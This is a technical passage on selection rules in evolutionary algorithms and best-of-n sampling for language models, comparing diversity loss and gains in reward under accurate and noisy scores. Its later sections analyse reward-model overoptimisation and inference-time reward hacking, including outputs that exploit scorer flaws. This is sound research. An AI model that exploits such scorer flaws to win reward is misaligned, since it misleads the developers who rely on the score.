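For a tournament of size n, substituting the weight n·u^(n−1) into the KL integral gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table pairs each tournament with the wheel that produces the same gain. D is calculated assuming a large population and independent picks. The last column shows the effective sample size as a share of N, which equals 1 divided by the average of w².

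| Rule | I | V | KL (nats) | Total variation | Expected D | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, n = 2 | 0.564 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Wheel, β = 1.77σ | 0.564 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Tournament, n = 4 | 1.029 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Wheel, β = 0.97σ | 1.029 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Tournament, n = 10 | 1.539 | 0.34 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
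| Wheel, β = 0.65σ | 1.539 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

By most of these measures, roulette-wheel selection reduces diversity less than tournament selection does. At the same selection intensity as a ten-way tournament, it has a 16% lower KL divergence and a 20% lower total variation distance, loses fewer of the original candidates, and leaves the spread of the scores intact.

The reason is that the wheel gives lower-ranked candidates more weight. A candidate one standard deviation below the mean has a weight of 0.07 on the wheel, but less than one in a million in the ten-way tournament. The tournament also caps weights at 10, while the wheel gives a candidate three standard deviations above the mean a weight of about 31. Because the wheel gets more of its gain from a few very high scorers, it can keep more of the mediocre ones.

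The same feature explains the last column. Two members of the new population are about twice as likely to be copies of the same original under the wheel as under the ten-way tournament. The wheel keeps more candidates, but it distributes copies among them less evenly.

No selection rule with the same mean score has a lower KL divergence than the exponential wheel. The logarithm of the wheel's weight is linear in the score, so its average is I²/2 under every rule that produces that mean. Any other rule's KL divergence is therefore I²/2 plus the KL divergence of its output distribution from the wheel's, which cannot be negative. For the ten-way tournament, this second term is 0.22 nats. The argument does not extend to total variation or D, for which the wheel's advantage is only a calculated result for normal scores.

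### Skewed and bounded scores

The distribution of the scores determines how much more diversity the wheel preserves than the tournament. The next table repeats the comparison with a ten-way tournament for three distributions, with the wheel set to match the tournament's gain in each case.

| Distribution of scores | I | V: tournament | V: wheel | KL: tournament | KL: wheel | Total variation: tournament | Total variation: wheel |
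|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1.417 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Normal | 1.539 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Exponential | 1.929 | 1.55 | 8.58 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

When the scores are evenly spread between two limits, the saving almost disappears because there are no exceptionally high scores for the wheel to weight heavily. Near the top of the range, the tournament's weight, 10u⁹, is also very close to an exponential curve, so the two rules select in nearly the same way.

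With exponentially distributed scores, the saving is large in theory. If the scores have standard deviation σ, the wheel turns them into another exponential distribution with a longer tail, for which V = (1 + I)² and KL = I − ln(1 + I). The calculation works only if β is greater than σ, because otherwise the average of e^(r/β) is infinite. Even at the setting in the table, β = 1.52σ, the average of w² is infinite, so the effective share tends to zero as the population grows. In any real pool of answers, a handful of top scorers would fill many of the places. The theoretical saving also depends on scores so high that a modest sample would seldom contain them.

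The plain wheel can also increase the variance when scores have a long upper tail. For exponentially distributed scores starting at zero, σ = M and γ = 2, so I = 1 and V = 2.

If an answer can only be right or wrong, the choice of rule makes no difference when the gain in mean score is the same. Suppose 20% of answers are right. A tournament of four, with ties broken at random, raises this to 59%, as does an exponential wheel with β = 0.57 and scores of 0 and 1. The mean score is the share of right answers, so two rules with the same gain must assign the same weight to each right answer and the same weight to each wrong one, which makes all the distances and the expected D identical.

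### Losses from spinning the wheel

The weights determine only the expected number of copies. With independent spins, the number of copies for a candidate expected to get 3.6 has a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the candidate could get none. *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Methods in Evolutionary Algorithms* experimentally demonstrates this kind of sampling error for both roulette wheels and tournaments.

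Stillwell credits the remedy to Baker, who judged sampling methods by their bias and spread. Bias is the difference between a candidate's actual chance of selection and the chance it should have. Spread is the range in the number of copies it might receive. Independent spins have no bias but the widest possible spread, from 0 to N. Stochastic universal sampling, the single spin with N evenly spaced pointers, has the smallest spread possible without bias. By Goldberg and Deb's count, it takes a number of steps proportional to N, whereas the simplest way of spinning a wheel N times takes a number proportional to N².

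Stochastic universal sampling reduces D to the total variation distance, as it did for tournaments. At the lowest intensity in the matched table, this nearly halves the exponential wheel's loss, from 0.42 to 0.22. At the highest intensity, the loss falls only from 0.64 to 0.56, because selection causes most of it.

Over many rounds, the random losses add up even when all candidates have the same score. In their equal-score experiments, Gulayeva and colleagues counted the rounds until all candidates were identical. With independent spins, this took an average of 205 rounds for 100 candidates, 394 for 200 and 818 for 400, or about twice the population size. With stochastic universal sampling, it never happened in 100,000 rounds.

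With the plain wheel, selection needs about 1,400 rounds for the best candidate to take over a population of 256, but chance alone would make the population uniform in roughly 500. So with independent spins, the candidate that takes over may well be one of the other high scorers. Goldberg and Deb's simulations of the wheel used stochastic universal sampling, which avoids most of this noise.

Better sampling does not remove the randomness introduced by ranking equal-scoring candidates at random. Gulayeva and colleagues also ranked such candidates at random in every round and weighted them by rank. With weights from 0 to 2, a population of 300 became uniform after about 1,195 rounds with stochastic universal sampling and 448 with independent spins. With weights from 0.8 to 1.2, it took 5,064 and 586 rounds, respectively. The sampling method made less difference with the wider range of weights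 because much of the randomness then came from the ranking itself.

Language-model researchers use essentially the same single-spin method, which they call systematic resampling, and it still removes low-weight candidates. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) note that if an unfinished answer's expected number of copies is below one, it is dropped with probability 1 minus that number. Their method favours answers to which the language model assigns a high probability, without using a reward model. But a low weight halfway through an answer is a poor guide to whether the finished answer will be wrong.

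Systematic resampling resets all survivors to equal weight, so it has to turn every difference in weight into a whole number of copies. Ahmadi and colleagues replaced it with Chopthin, an existing algorithm that allows unequal weights as long as the largest is no more than about 5.8 times the smallest. Chopthin leaves answers of moderate weight alone, splits very heavy ones into several copies, and removes some of the lightest at random. The lightest answers that survive gain weight to make up for those removed.

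On MATH500, with 32 answers in progress at a time, a 7-billion-parameter model finished with an average of 15.2 distinct answers under Chopthin and 13.0 under systematic resampling. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, Chopthin raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer. When Ahmadi and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote under both methods, Chopthin was more accurate in only 9 of the 15 combinations and less accurate in 4.

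## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a tournament of size n in which the entrants are samples from the reference policy. If a thousand people send the same prompt to a best-of-16 system, they receive the winners of a thousand separate tournaments of 16.

Best-of-n sampling exactly matches tournament selection with replacement because both draw their candidates independently. An output at score rank u therefore has weight n·u^(n−1). The tournament formulas for selection intensity, selection variance and total variation distance also apply unchanged, as long as no two outputs tie and no single output has a large share of the reference policy's probability.

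Loss of diversity, D, applies less directly to best-of-n sampling because it needs a fixed pool of answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an upper bound on the total variation distance for best-of-n of (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)). The actual distance can be smaller when there are ties or repeated outputs. The bound is the same as Blickle and Thiele's 1995 formula for loss of diversity in tournament selection.

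The ranks also give a win rate, the probability that the returned output outscores one fresh sample. If we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside at random as the fresh sample, it has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1) for any reward.

| n | I (normal scores) | Win rate | Total variation | KL (nats) |
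|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 0.95 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 5.91 |

Real rewards follow the predicted curve only roughly. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) used best-of-n to repair answers from models that add a hidden statistical signal to their text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean reward rose approximately as 0.68σ√(ln n). This agrees with the tournament formula at n = 2, but at n = 4 it gives a gain of 0.80 standard deviations, while the formula predicts 1.03. Such a shortfall would appear if σ included differences between prompts, because best-of-n chooses only among answers to the same prompt and cannot exploit those differences.

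### Deriving the KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the winners. With w = n·u^(n−1), the logarithm splits into two parts:

ln w = ln n + (n − 1) ln u

The first part is a constant. For the second we need the average of ln u over the winners, which is ∫ n·u^(n−1) ln u du. Integrating by parts gives −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The ln n term is the KL divergence of a stricter method that returns only outputs from the top 1/n of the distribution. Best-of-n returns a lower-ranked output when none of its n samples reaches the top 1/n, which makes its KL divergence up to 1 nat smaller.

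Beirami and colleagues analyse the stricter method under the name rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an output clears a fixed score threshold. If it accepts only the top 1/16 of outputs, it needs 16 samples on average, like best-of-16. It wins 97% of comparisons with a fresh sample, compared with 94% for best-of-16, but its KL divergence is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. If we loosen the threshold until the KL divergence also falls to 1.84, the win rate drops to 92%. So rewind-and-repeat wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but less often for the same KL divergence.

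For normally distributed scores, the exponential wheel achieves the largest possible gain for a given KL, √(2·KL) standard deviations, matching Mroueh's bound. Best-of-n achieves 91% of that gain at n = 2 and 92% at n = 16.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n until Beirami and colleagues showed that the true value can be lower. This is because a common output's weight is an average over the ranks it covers, as is the weight of tied outputs if ties are broken at random. Averaging makes the weights more equal, which lowers the KL divergence because the function w ln w curves upwards. Total variation distance also falls or stays the same.

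Mroueh proves the bound differently, and the proof covers tied scores and infinite sets of outputs. Mroueh first calculates the KL divergence between the distribution of the largest of n exponential random variables and that of a single one, which is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh then transforms these variables into rewards, and the rewards into outputs. These transformations can merge distinct cases but never split one, so the divergence never increases. The formula is exact if the rewards are continuous and each output has a different reward.

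With a finite set of outputs and a single best one, the KL divergence also has a ceiling of −ln p, where p is the best output's original probability. The KL divergence approaches this ceiling as n grows, because best-of-n then returns the best output nearly every time. For ten equally likely outputs, the ceiling is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.36 nats, close to the formula's 1.40. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 2.30 nats, but the formula gives 3.62.

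The KL divergence can approach its ceiling unevenly. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, once best-of-n reliably finds the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only when n reaches the thousands and the rare output starts to appear.

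The size of the error depends on how often the model repeats itself. When no scores tie, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two samples are identical. If one pair of samples in a million matches, the error for best-of-16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long answers to open questions match much less often than that, but short factual answers match more often. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B, one of Google's open models, and for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already far from the true value at n ≈ 20. They propose an estimator that uses the model's own probability for the returned answer, and it stays close to the exact value in their examples.

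Studies that plot reward against the formula have therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy, and the true trade-off between reward and distance from that policy is at least as good as the one they report.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

The selection weight is at most n even when outputs tie or repeat. Best-of-n sampling can return an output only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's probability p, whichever reward model is used.

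Mroueh's table of bounds contains the same limit in another form. It includes a bound on the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that emphasise the largest weights more as a parameter α increases. As α goes to infinity, the bound for best-of-n becomes ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible weight.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that best-of-n finds a rare way of fooling the scorer only if the base model produces it within n draws. If one output in 100,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, best-of-16 returns such an output about once in 6,250 prompts, and best-of-100 about once in 1,000.

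Best-of-n has no matching limit on how rare it can make an output. If the lowest-scoring output has probability p, best-of-n returns it only when all n samples are that output, so its probability falls to p^n. If the reference policy gives that output 10% of the time, best-of-16 would return it once in 10¹⁶ answers.

### From scores to texts

Output entropy measures the diversity of outputs more directly than total variation distance or KL divergence, neither of which shows whether the distribution has narrowed. The entropy depends on which outputs the reward model prefers.

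Let p be an output's probability under the reference policy and q its probability after selection. Call −ln p the output's surprise, so that rare outputs have high surprise. The entropy after selection is −Σ q ln q. Writing ln q as ln p + ln(q/p) gives

entropy after selection = average surprise of the winners − KL

Before selection, the average surprise is the entropy of the reference policy. Selection therefore raises entropy if the winners' average surprise exceeds this value by more than the KL divergence, and lowers it otherwise.

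Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a flower, and the model outputs "rose" 70% of the time and "tulip", "iris" and "dahlia" 10% of the time each. Two reward models rank dahlia above iris and iris above tulip, but one ranks rose first and the other ranks it last. The table shows the effect of best-of-2 in each case.

| | Reference policy | Rose scores highest | Rose scores lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
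| Rose | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Tulip | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Iris | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Dahlia | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Average surprise (nats) | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.25 |

The same rule with the same n more than halves the entropy in one case and raises it by a third in the other. In the second case, where rose scores lowest, entropy peaks at 1.36 nats for n = 4, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four outputs. By n = 10, dahlia is selected 65% of the time and entropy has fallen to 0.92 nats. With a single top-scoring output, entropy always approaches zero as n grows.

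A small KL divergence can accompany a large loss of entropy. Suppose a model gives a stock reply half the time and otherwise one of a million equally likely replies. If the reward model scores the stock reply highest and all the others equally, best-of-2 returns the stock reply 75% of the time. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.13 nats, but the entropy falls from 7.6 to 4.0 nats.

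For long texts, the change in entropy depends far more on the correlation between reward and surprise than on the KL divergence. Suppose the surprise of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 15 nats and a correlation ρ with the reward. If the relationship is linear and the scores are normal, best-of-16 raises the winners' average surprise by ρ × 1.77 × 15 nats. A ρ of about 0.07 is enough to offset the KL divergence of 1.84 nats. Entropy rises if ρ is above that value and falls if it is below, as it is whenever the reward favours typical answers. Beirami and colleagues used the model's own log-probability for the answer as one of the rewards in their Gemma tests, which makes ρ equal to −1, the strongest possible preference for typical answers.

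Higher entropy may not mean more variety that a reader would notice. Longer texts tend to be more surprising as a whole because they have more words, so a reward model that scores longer texts higher can raise the entropy without adding new ideas. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) gives the example of a model that is equally likely to choose either of two near-synonyms and continues almost identically after either. Its entropy at that step is ln 2, yet the resulting texts are nearly the same. The paper found only a weak correlation between its entropy-based measure and the variety of wording in the samples.

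The selection weight also applies to ideas if we group outputs by the idea they express. An idea's share after selection is its share before, multiplied by the average weight of its outputs. If scores are independent of ideas, every group has an average weight of 1 and the mix of ideas stays the same, however large n is.

If one idea does score better, the mix shifts, but often by much less than the overall KL divergence suggests. Suppose a model splits evenly between two story ideas whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but one idea's mean score is half a standard deviation higher. Best-of-2 returns the favoured idea 57% of the time. Best-of-16 returns it 71% of the time, which raises the chance that two independent answers share an idea from 50% to 59%. Only about 0.09 of the 1.84 nats of KL divergence for best-of-16 comes from the shift between ideas. The rest comes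 from choosing better-scoring versions of each idea.

### Pass/fail rewards

Some rewards only record whether an answer is right. A program passes its tests or fails them, for instance. If each sample passes with probability p, best-of-n fails only when all n samples fail, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the reward is pass/fail and each sample passes with probability p = 0.2, best-of-16 sampling succeeds 97% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.44 nats, below the 1.84 given by the standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. However large n is, the divergence can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

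Passing answers all have the same score, so if ties are broken at random, selection makes each more common by the same factor. Suppose 15% of samples solve a problem correctly by algebra and 5% by geometry. After best-of-16, the shares are 73% and 24%, still about three to one. Wrong answers largely disappear, which lowers the overall entropy if they were varied.

This depends on how the picker breaks ties. Returning the first passing answer adds no further selection, because the samples are in random order. Returning the shortest one also selects for length, so methods that take longer to explain would become less common.

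The success formula applies to one prompt at a time. Because p varies between prompts, using the average p in the formula overestimates the overall success rate. If p is 0.4 on half the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.2, for which the formula gives 97% with n = 16, but best-of-16 actually succeeds on just under 50% of prompts.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared best-of-n sampling from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning, on 398 prompts. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, the original model needed about eight images on average to match one from the trained model. The number varied widely between prompts. On the four fifths of prompts that did not specify where objects should be, a person looking through three images found a correct one about as often as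 a single image from the trained model was correct. On prompts that did specify positions, a person looking through eight images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

The trained model also solved 20 prompts on which the original failed in all 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of them. A success rate of one in a thousand would produce roughly this pattern, with a 12% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. For such prompts, best-of-n preserves the full range of correct images in principle, but a developer would rarely generate enough samples to see any of them.

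### Measured diversity

Researchers have measured the diversity of best-of-n outputs mainly across prompts, taking one answer to each of many questions. Verma and colleagues calculated the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number) over a whole set of watermarked answers. They compared ordinary sampling with best-of-2 for two models and two kinds of watermark.

| Model | Watermark | One sample | Best-of-2 | Change |
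|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that best-of-n preserves diversity across the dataset and sometimes enhances it. The Llama results fit this conclusion better than the Phi-3 results, because the type-token ratio rose for Llama but fell by slightly more for Phi-3. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so a reward model that favours longer or shorter responses can change the ratio without affecting how varied the vocabulary is. Best-of-2 is also very mild selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats.

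Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested stronger selection in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human summaries, then applied best-of-16 with a reward model trained on human preferences. They compared one summary per post across 500 posts. The best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the imitation model's, both in wording (adjusted for length) and in meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. A model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences did lose some variety across posts, so Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model could not fully explain the loss.

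Neither result shows how varied the answers to a single prompt are. A system that always gave the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to every prompt, would appear extremely diverse when measured across prompts, yet a user who pressed "regenerate" would never see a new answer. Selection could remove nearly all of the variety within each prompt, and a measure across prompts might not detect it.

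Verma and colleagues distinguish variety within a prompt, which they say best-of-n reduces by definition, from variety across the dataset, which they say is what users experience. Best-of-n does return only one of n candidates, but it can increase the variety of answers across repeated uses of the same prompt, as it did when rose scored lowest. Variety within a prompt also matters to users, because it determines whether thousands of people who ask for a story about a dragon all get the same one.

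Kirk and colleagues measured variety within prompts, using 16 summaries of each post, but only for the imitation model and the model trained by reinforcement learning. Doing the same for best-of-16 by brute force would take 16 × 16 × 500 = 128,000 summaries. Bhatnagar tested up to 1,024 images per prompt, but counted how many were correct, not how many were different.

Reusing samples reduces the number of answers needed to estimate diversity. Bhatnagar calculates the accuracy of best-of-n from a fixed set of images by averaging over every possible subset of size n, and the same approach works for diversity. For each prompt, 64 answers are drawn, scored and split at random into two halves of 32. Within each half, the answer in kth place from the bottom is the best of a random 16 with probability C(k − 1, 15)/C(32, 16), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Comparing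 every answer in one half with every answer in the other, and weighting each pair by the product of their probabilities, gives an unbiased estimate of how similar two independent best-of-16 answers would be. For 500 prompts, this takes 32,000 answers, a quarter of the brute-force number. The top answer in each half has a probability of 1/2, so the estimate for any one prompt would be noisy, but the average over 500 prompts would be much less noisy.

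## Selection on an inaccurate score

A selection rule that uses only ranks removes as much diversity with an inaccurate score as with an accurate one, but the gain in true reward depends on the score's accuracy. A developer with a poor reward model therefore loses as much diversity as one with a good model, and may gain little true reward.

### A tournament with noisy scores

Miller and Goldberg calculated the gain from a tournament in which each score is the candidate's true fitness plus a random error. If fitness and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_F and σ_N, the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_F² + σ_N²). A tournament of intensity I then raises the mean score by I times that amount.

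Only part of this rise is real, because high scorers tend to have had lucky errors. Among candidates whose score is some distance above the mean, true fitness is above its own mean by a fraction σ_F²/(σ_F² + σ_N²) of that distance, on average. Multiplying the rise in score by this fraction gives

gain in true fitness = I·σ_F²/√(σ_F² + σ_N²) = I·ρ·σ_F

where ρ = σ_F/√(σ_F² + σ_N²) is the correlation between score and true fitness.

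Miller and Goldberg tested the model on strings scored by their number of 1s. It accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm converged across a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels. For strings of 500 bits and pairwise tournaments with crossover, the model predicts that a population starting with half its bits set to 1 reaches 99% in about 54 rounds. Adding noise with the same variance as the initial population's fitness increases this to about 108 rounds. The noise slows convergence most late in the run, because true fitness varies less as the population converges while the noise stays the same size. As a result, ρ falls from 0.71 to 0.20.

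The next table applies the formula to a tournament of ten, which is equivalent to best-of-10 sampling, for a perfect score and for a score with a correlation of 0.5.

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward (standard deviations) | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Variance of true reward, after/before | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Total variation distance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
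| Expected D | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The inaccurate score halves the gain but reduces diversity as much as an accurate one would. With an accurate score, a tournament of three gains 0.85 standard deviations for a KL divergence of 0.43 nats. To gain 1.54 standard deviations with the inaccurate score, a developer would need a tournament of nearly 600, with a KL divergence of about 5.4 nats.

A score that has a correlation of 0.5 with quality picks the better of two random answers two thirds of the time. The star ratings that de Langhe and colleagues studied did so only 57% of the time, which for normally distributed scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. At that correlation, the best-rated of ten kettles would on average be about a third of a standard deviation better than a kettle chosen at random.

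This model never predicts a fall in true quality, however noisy the score. I rises with n, so the true gain does too, provided ρ is above zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reaches the same conclusion for normally distributed errors and, approximately, for very small bounded ones. It calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score overstates the improvement, and with ρ = 0.5 only a quarter of its rise is real.

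### Noise that favours different winners

When all candidates' scores have normally distributed noise of the same size, the candidate with the highest average score also has the highest median and 90th percentile. If some candidates' scores vary more than others', those can be three different candidates, and the selection rule determines which of them wins.

Goschin and colleagues illustrated this with a dice game called Die4. A player rolls one die repeatedly and adds up the results, but rolling a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Each candidate in the population is a target total at which to stop. High targets usually score zero and occasionally score high.

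The earlier proof that the roulette wheel favours the highest mean score assumes an infinite population that receives new scores every round. In the same setting, truncation selection, which copies only a top fraction θ of the population, favours the candidate with the highest score at that cut-off. With θ = 0.5 this is the highest median, and with θ = 0.1 it is the highest 90th percentile. Pairwise tournaments may never settle, because they favour whichever candidate wins more often against the current population, and that can change as the population changes.

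| Selection rule | Favours | Best target from 1 to 64 | Main winner among 10, 16 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | Highest mean | 17 or 18 | 16 |
| Truncation, top half | Highest median | 11 | 10 |
| Truncation, top tenth | Highest 90th percentile | 42 | 22 |
| Pairwise tournament | Nothing fixed | None | 16, with large swings |

The last column comes from simulations with 100 candidates over 1,000 rounds. A calculation confirms the figure for the roulette wheel. One more roll adds 17/6 points on average and loses the current total with probability 1/6, so it raises the expected total only while the current total is below 17.

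The swings under tournament selection occur because three targets beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Target 16 beats target 10 in 53.5% of contests, target 10 beats target 22 in 54.8%, and target 22 beats target 16 in 50.4%. In the infinite-population model, each target's share grows and shrinks in turn.

### Redrawn noise and fixed error

A Die4 strategy gets a new score every round, so good and bad luck average out over many rounds. But a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an answer it overrates will keep getting too high a score.

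Whether the score's errors are fixed or redrawn each round doesn't matter in a single round, because each answer receives only one score. The gain is then I·ρ·σ_F, as long as the errors are normal and unrelated to quality across the answers. Over many rounds, the difference matters a great deal. Take 1,000 candidates and a score with ρ = 0.5. If the errors are fixed, repeated selection without mutation converges on the highest scorer, whose score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean but whose true quality is only about 1.62 above it. If the errors are redrawn each round, a better candidate beats a worse one more than half the time. Selection therefore keeps favouring the truly best candidate, whose quality is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, although chance may eliminate it.

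Goschin and colleagues describe repeated scoring and averaging as a common response to noise, which requires more evaluations, but averaging a reward model's score with itself achieves nothing. Averaging several reward models can help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of four models has ρ = 0.5. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.76 with true quality. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, this drops to 0.59, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.63. Wahi warns that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases.

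### How true reward rises and falls

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised each proxy's score by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

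- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. It peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it cannot be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

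Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so their curves turned down later. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, and the paper concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

These curves are averages over many prompts. On one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

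The noisy tournament predicts the linear term, αd. For normally distributed scores, I is 91% of its upper limit, √(2·KL) or √2·d, at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000. Multiplying by ρ gives a true gain of roughly √2·ρ·d standard deviations, which is linear in d. The paper likewise attributes the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to selection on noise.

The downturn requires a different kind of error, one that makes some higher-ranked answers worse on average than some lower-ranked ones. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy rank u. The mean true reward of best-of-n is ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du. A larger n moves weight towards higher ranks, so if r(u) never falls as u rises, the mean never falls as n rises.

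This can happen when the proxy extends a pattern too far. The paper gives the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

Rare, very large errors have the same effect, even if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that one answer in 1,000 contains a quirk that gives it the top score. A sample of n answers contains no such answer with probability 0.999^n, so the true gain is 0.999^n times I. This gain peaks at 2.28 standard deviations at about n = 130, then falls to 1.19 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 10,000. If errors are normally distributed, errors this large are so rare that high scores remain good evidence of quality.

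*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so those data can't show which of the two forms is right.

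### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method can gain more than

σ√(2·min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

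where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part containing KL is the same √2·d limit as before. The part containing M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if the comparisons showed exactly which of these was best, choosing it would gain no more than a tournament with 2pM entrants, so the amount of data limits the gain as a tournament's size does. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow roughly in line with ln(pM). A smaller divergence forgoes some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy.

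The model leaves out generalisation, since comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, so the experiments are a useful check. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n that gave each proxy its highest gold score.

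For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained only 57%. The first two are too close to separate, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M for the larger proxies with accurate labels. Under either fit, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

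Aouad and colleagues also plotted the gold scores of all 8,192 answers for four of the prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. A short upper tail in the proxy scores would explain why the proxy score under best-of-n curved slightly downwards when plotted against d in the 2022 experiments. With normally distributed scores, the line would curve slightly upwards.

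### One turning point or several

A developer who sees true reward start to fall as n increases would like to know whether it could recover at a still larger n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would rule this out. It covers selection rules with a single setting, such as n, that meet two conditions:

- Raising the setting increases the weight of higher ranks relative to lower ones.
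- The rate at which the logarithm of the weight changes with the setting is greater at higher ranks.

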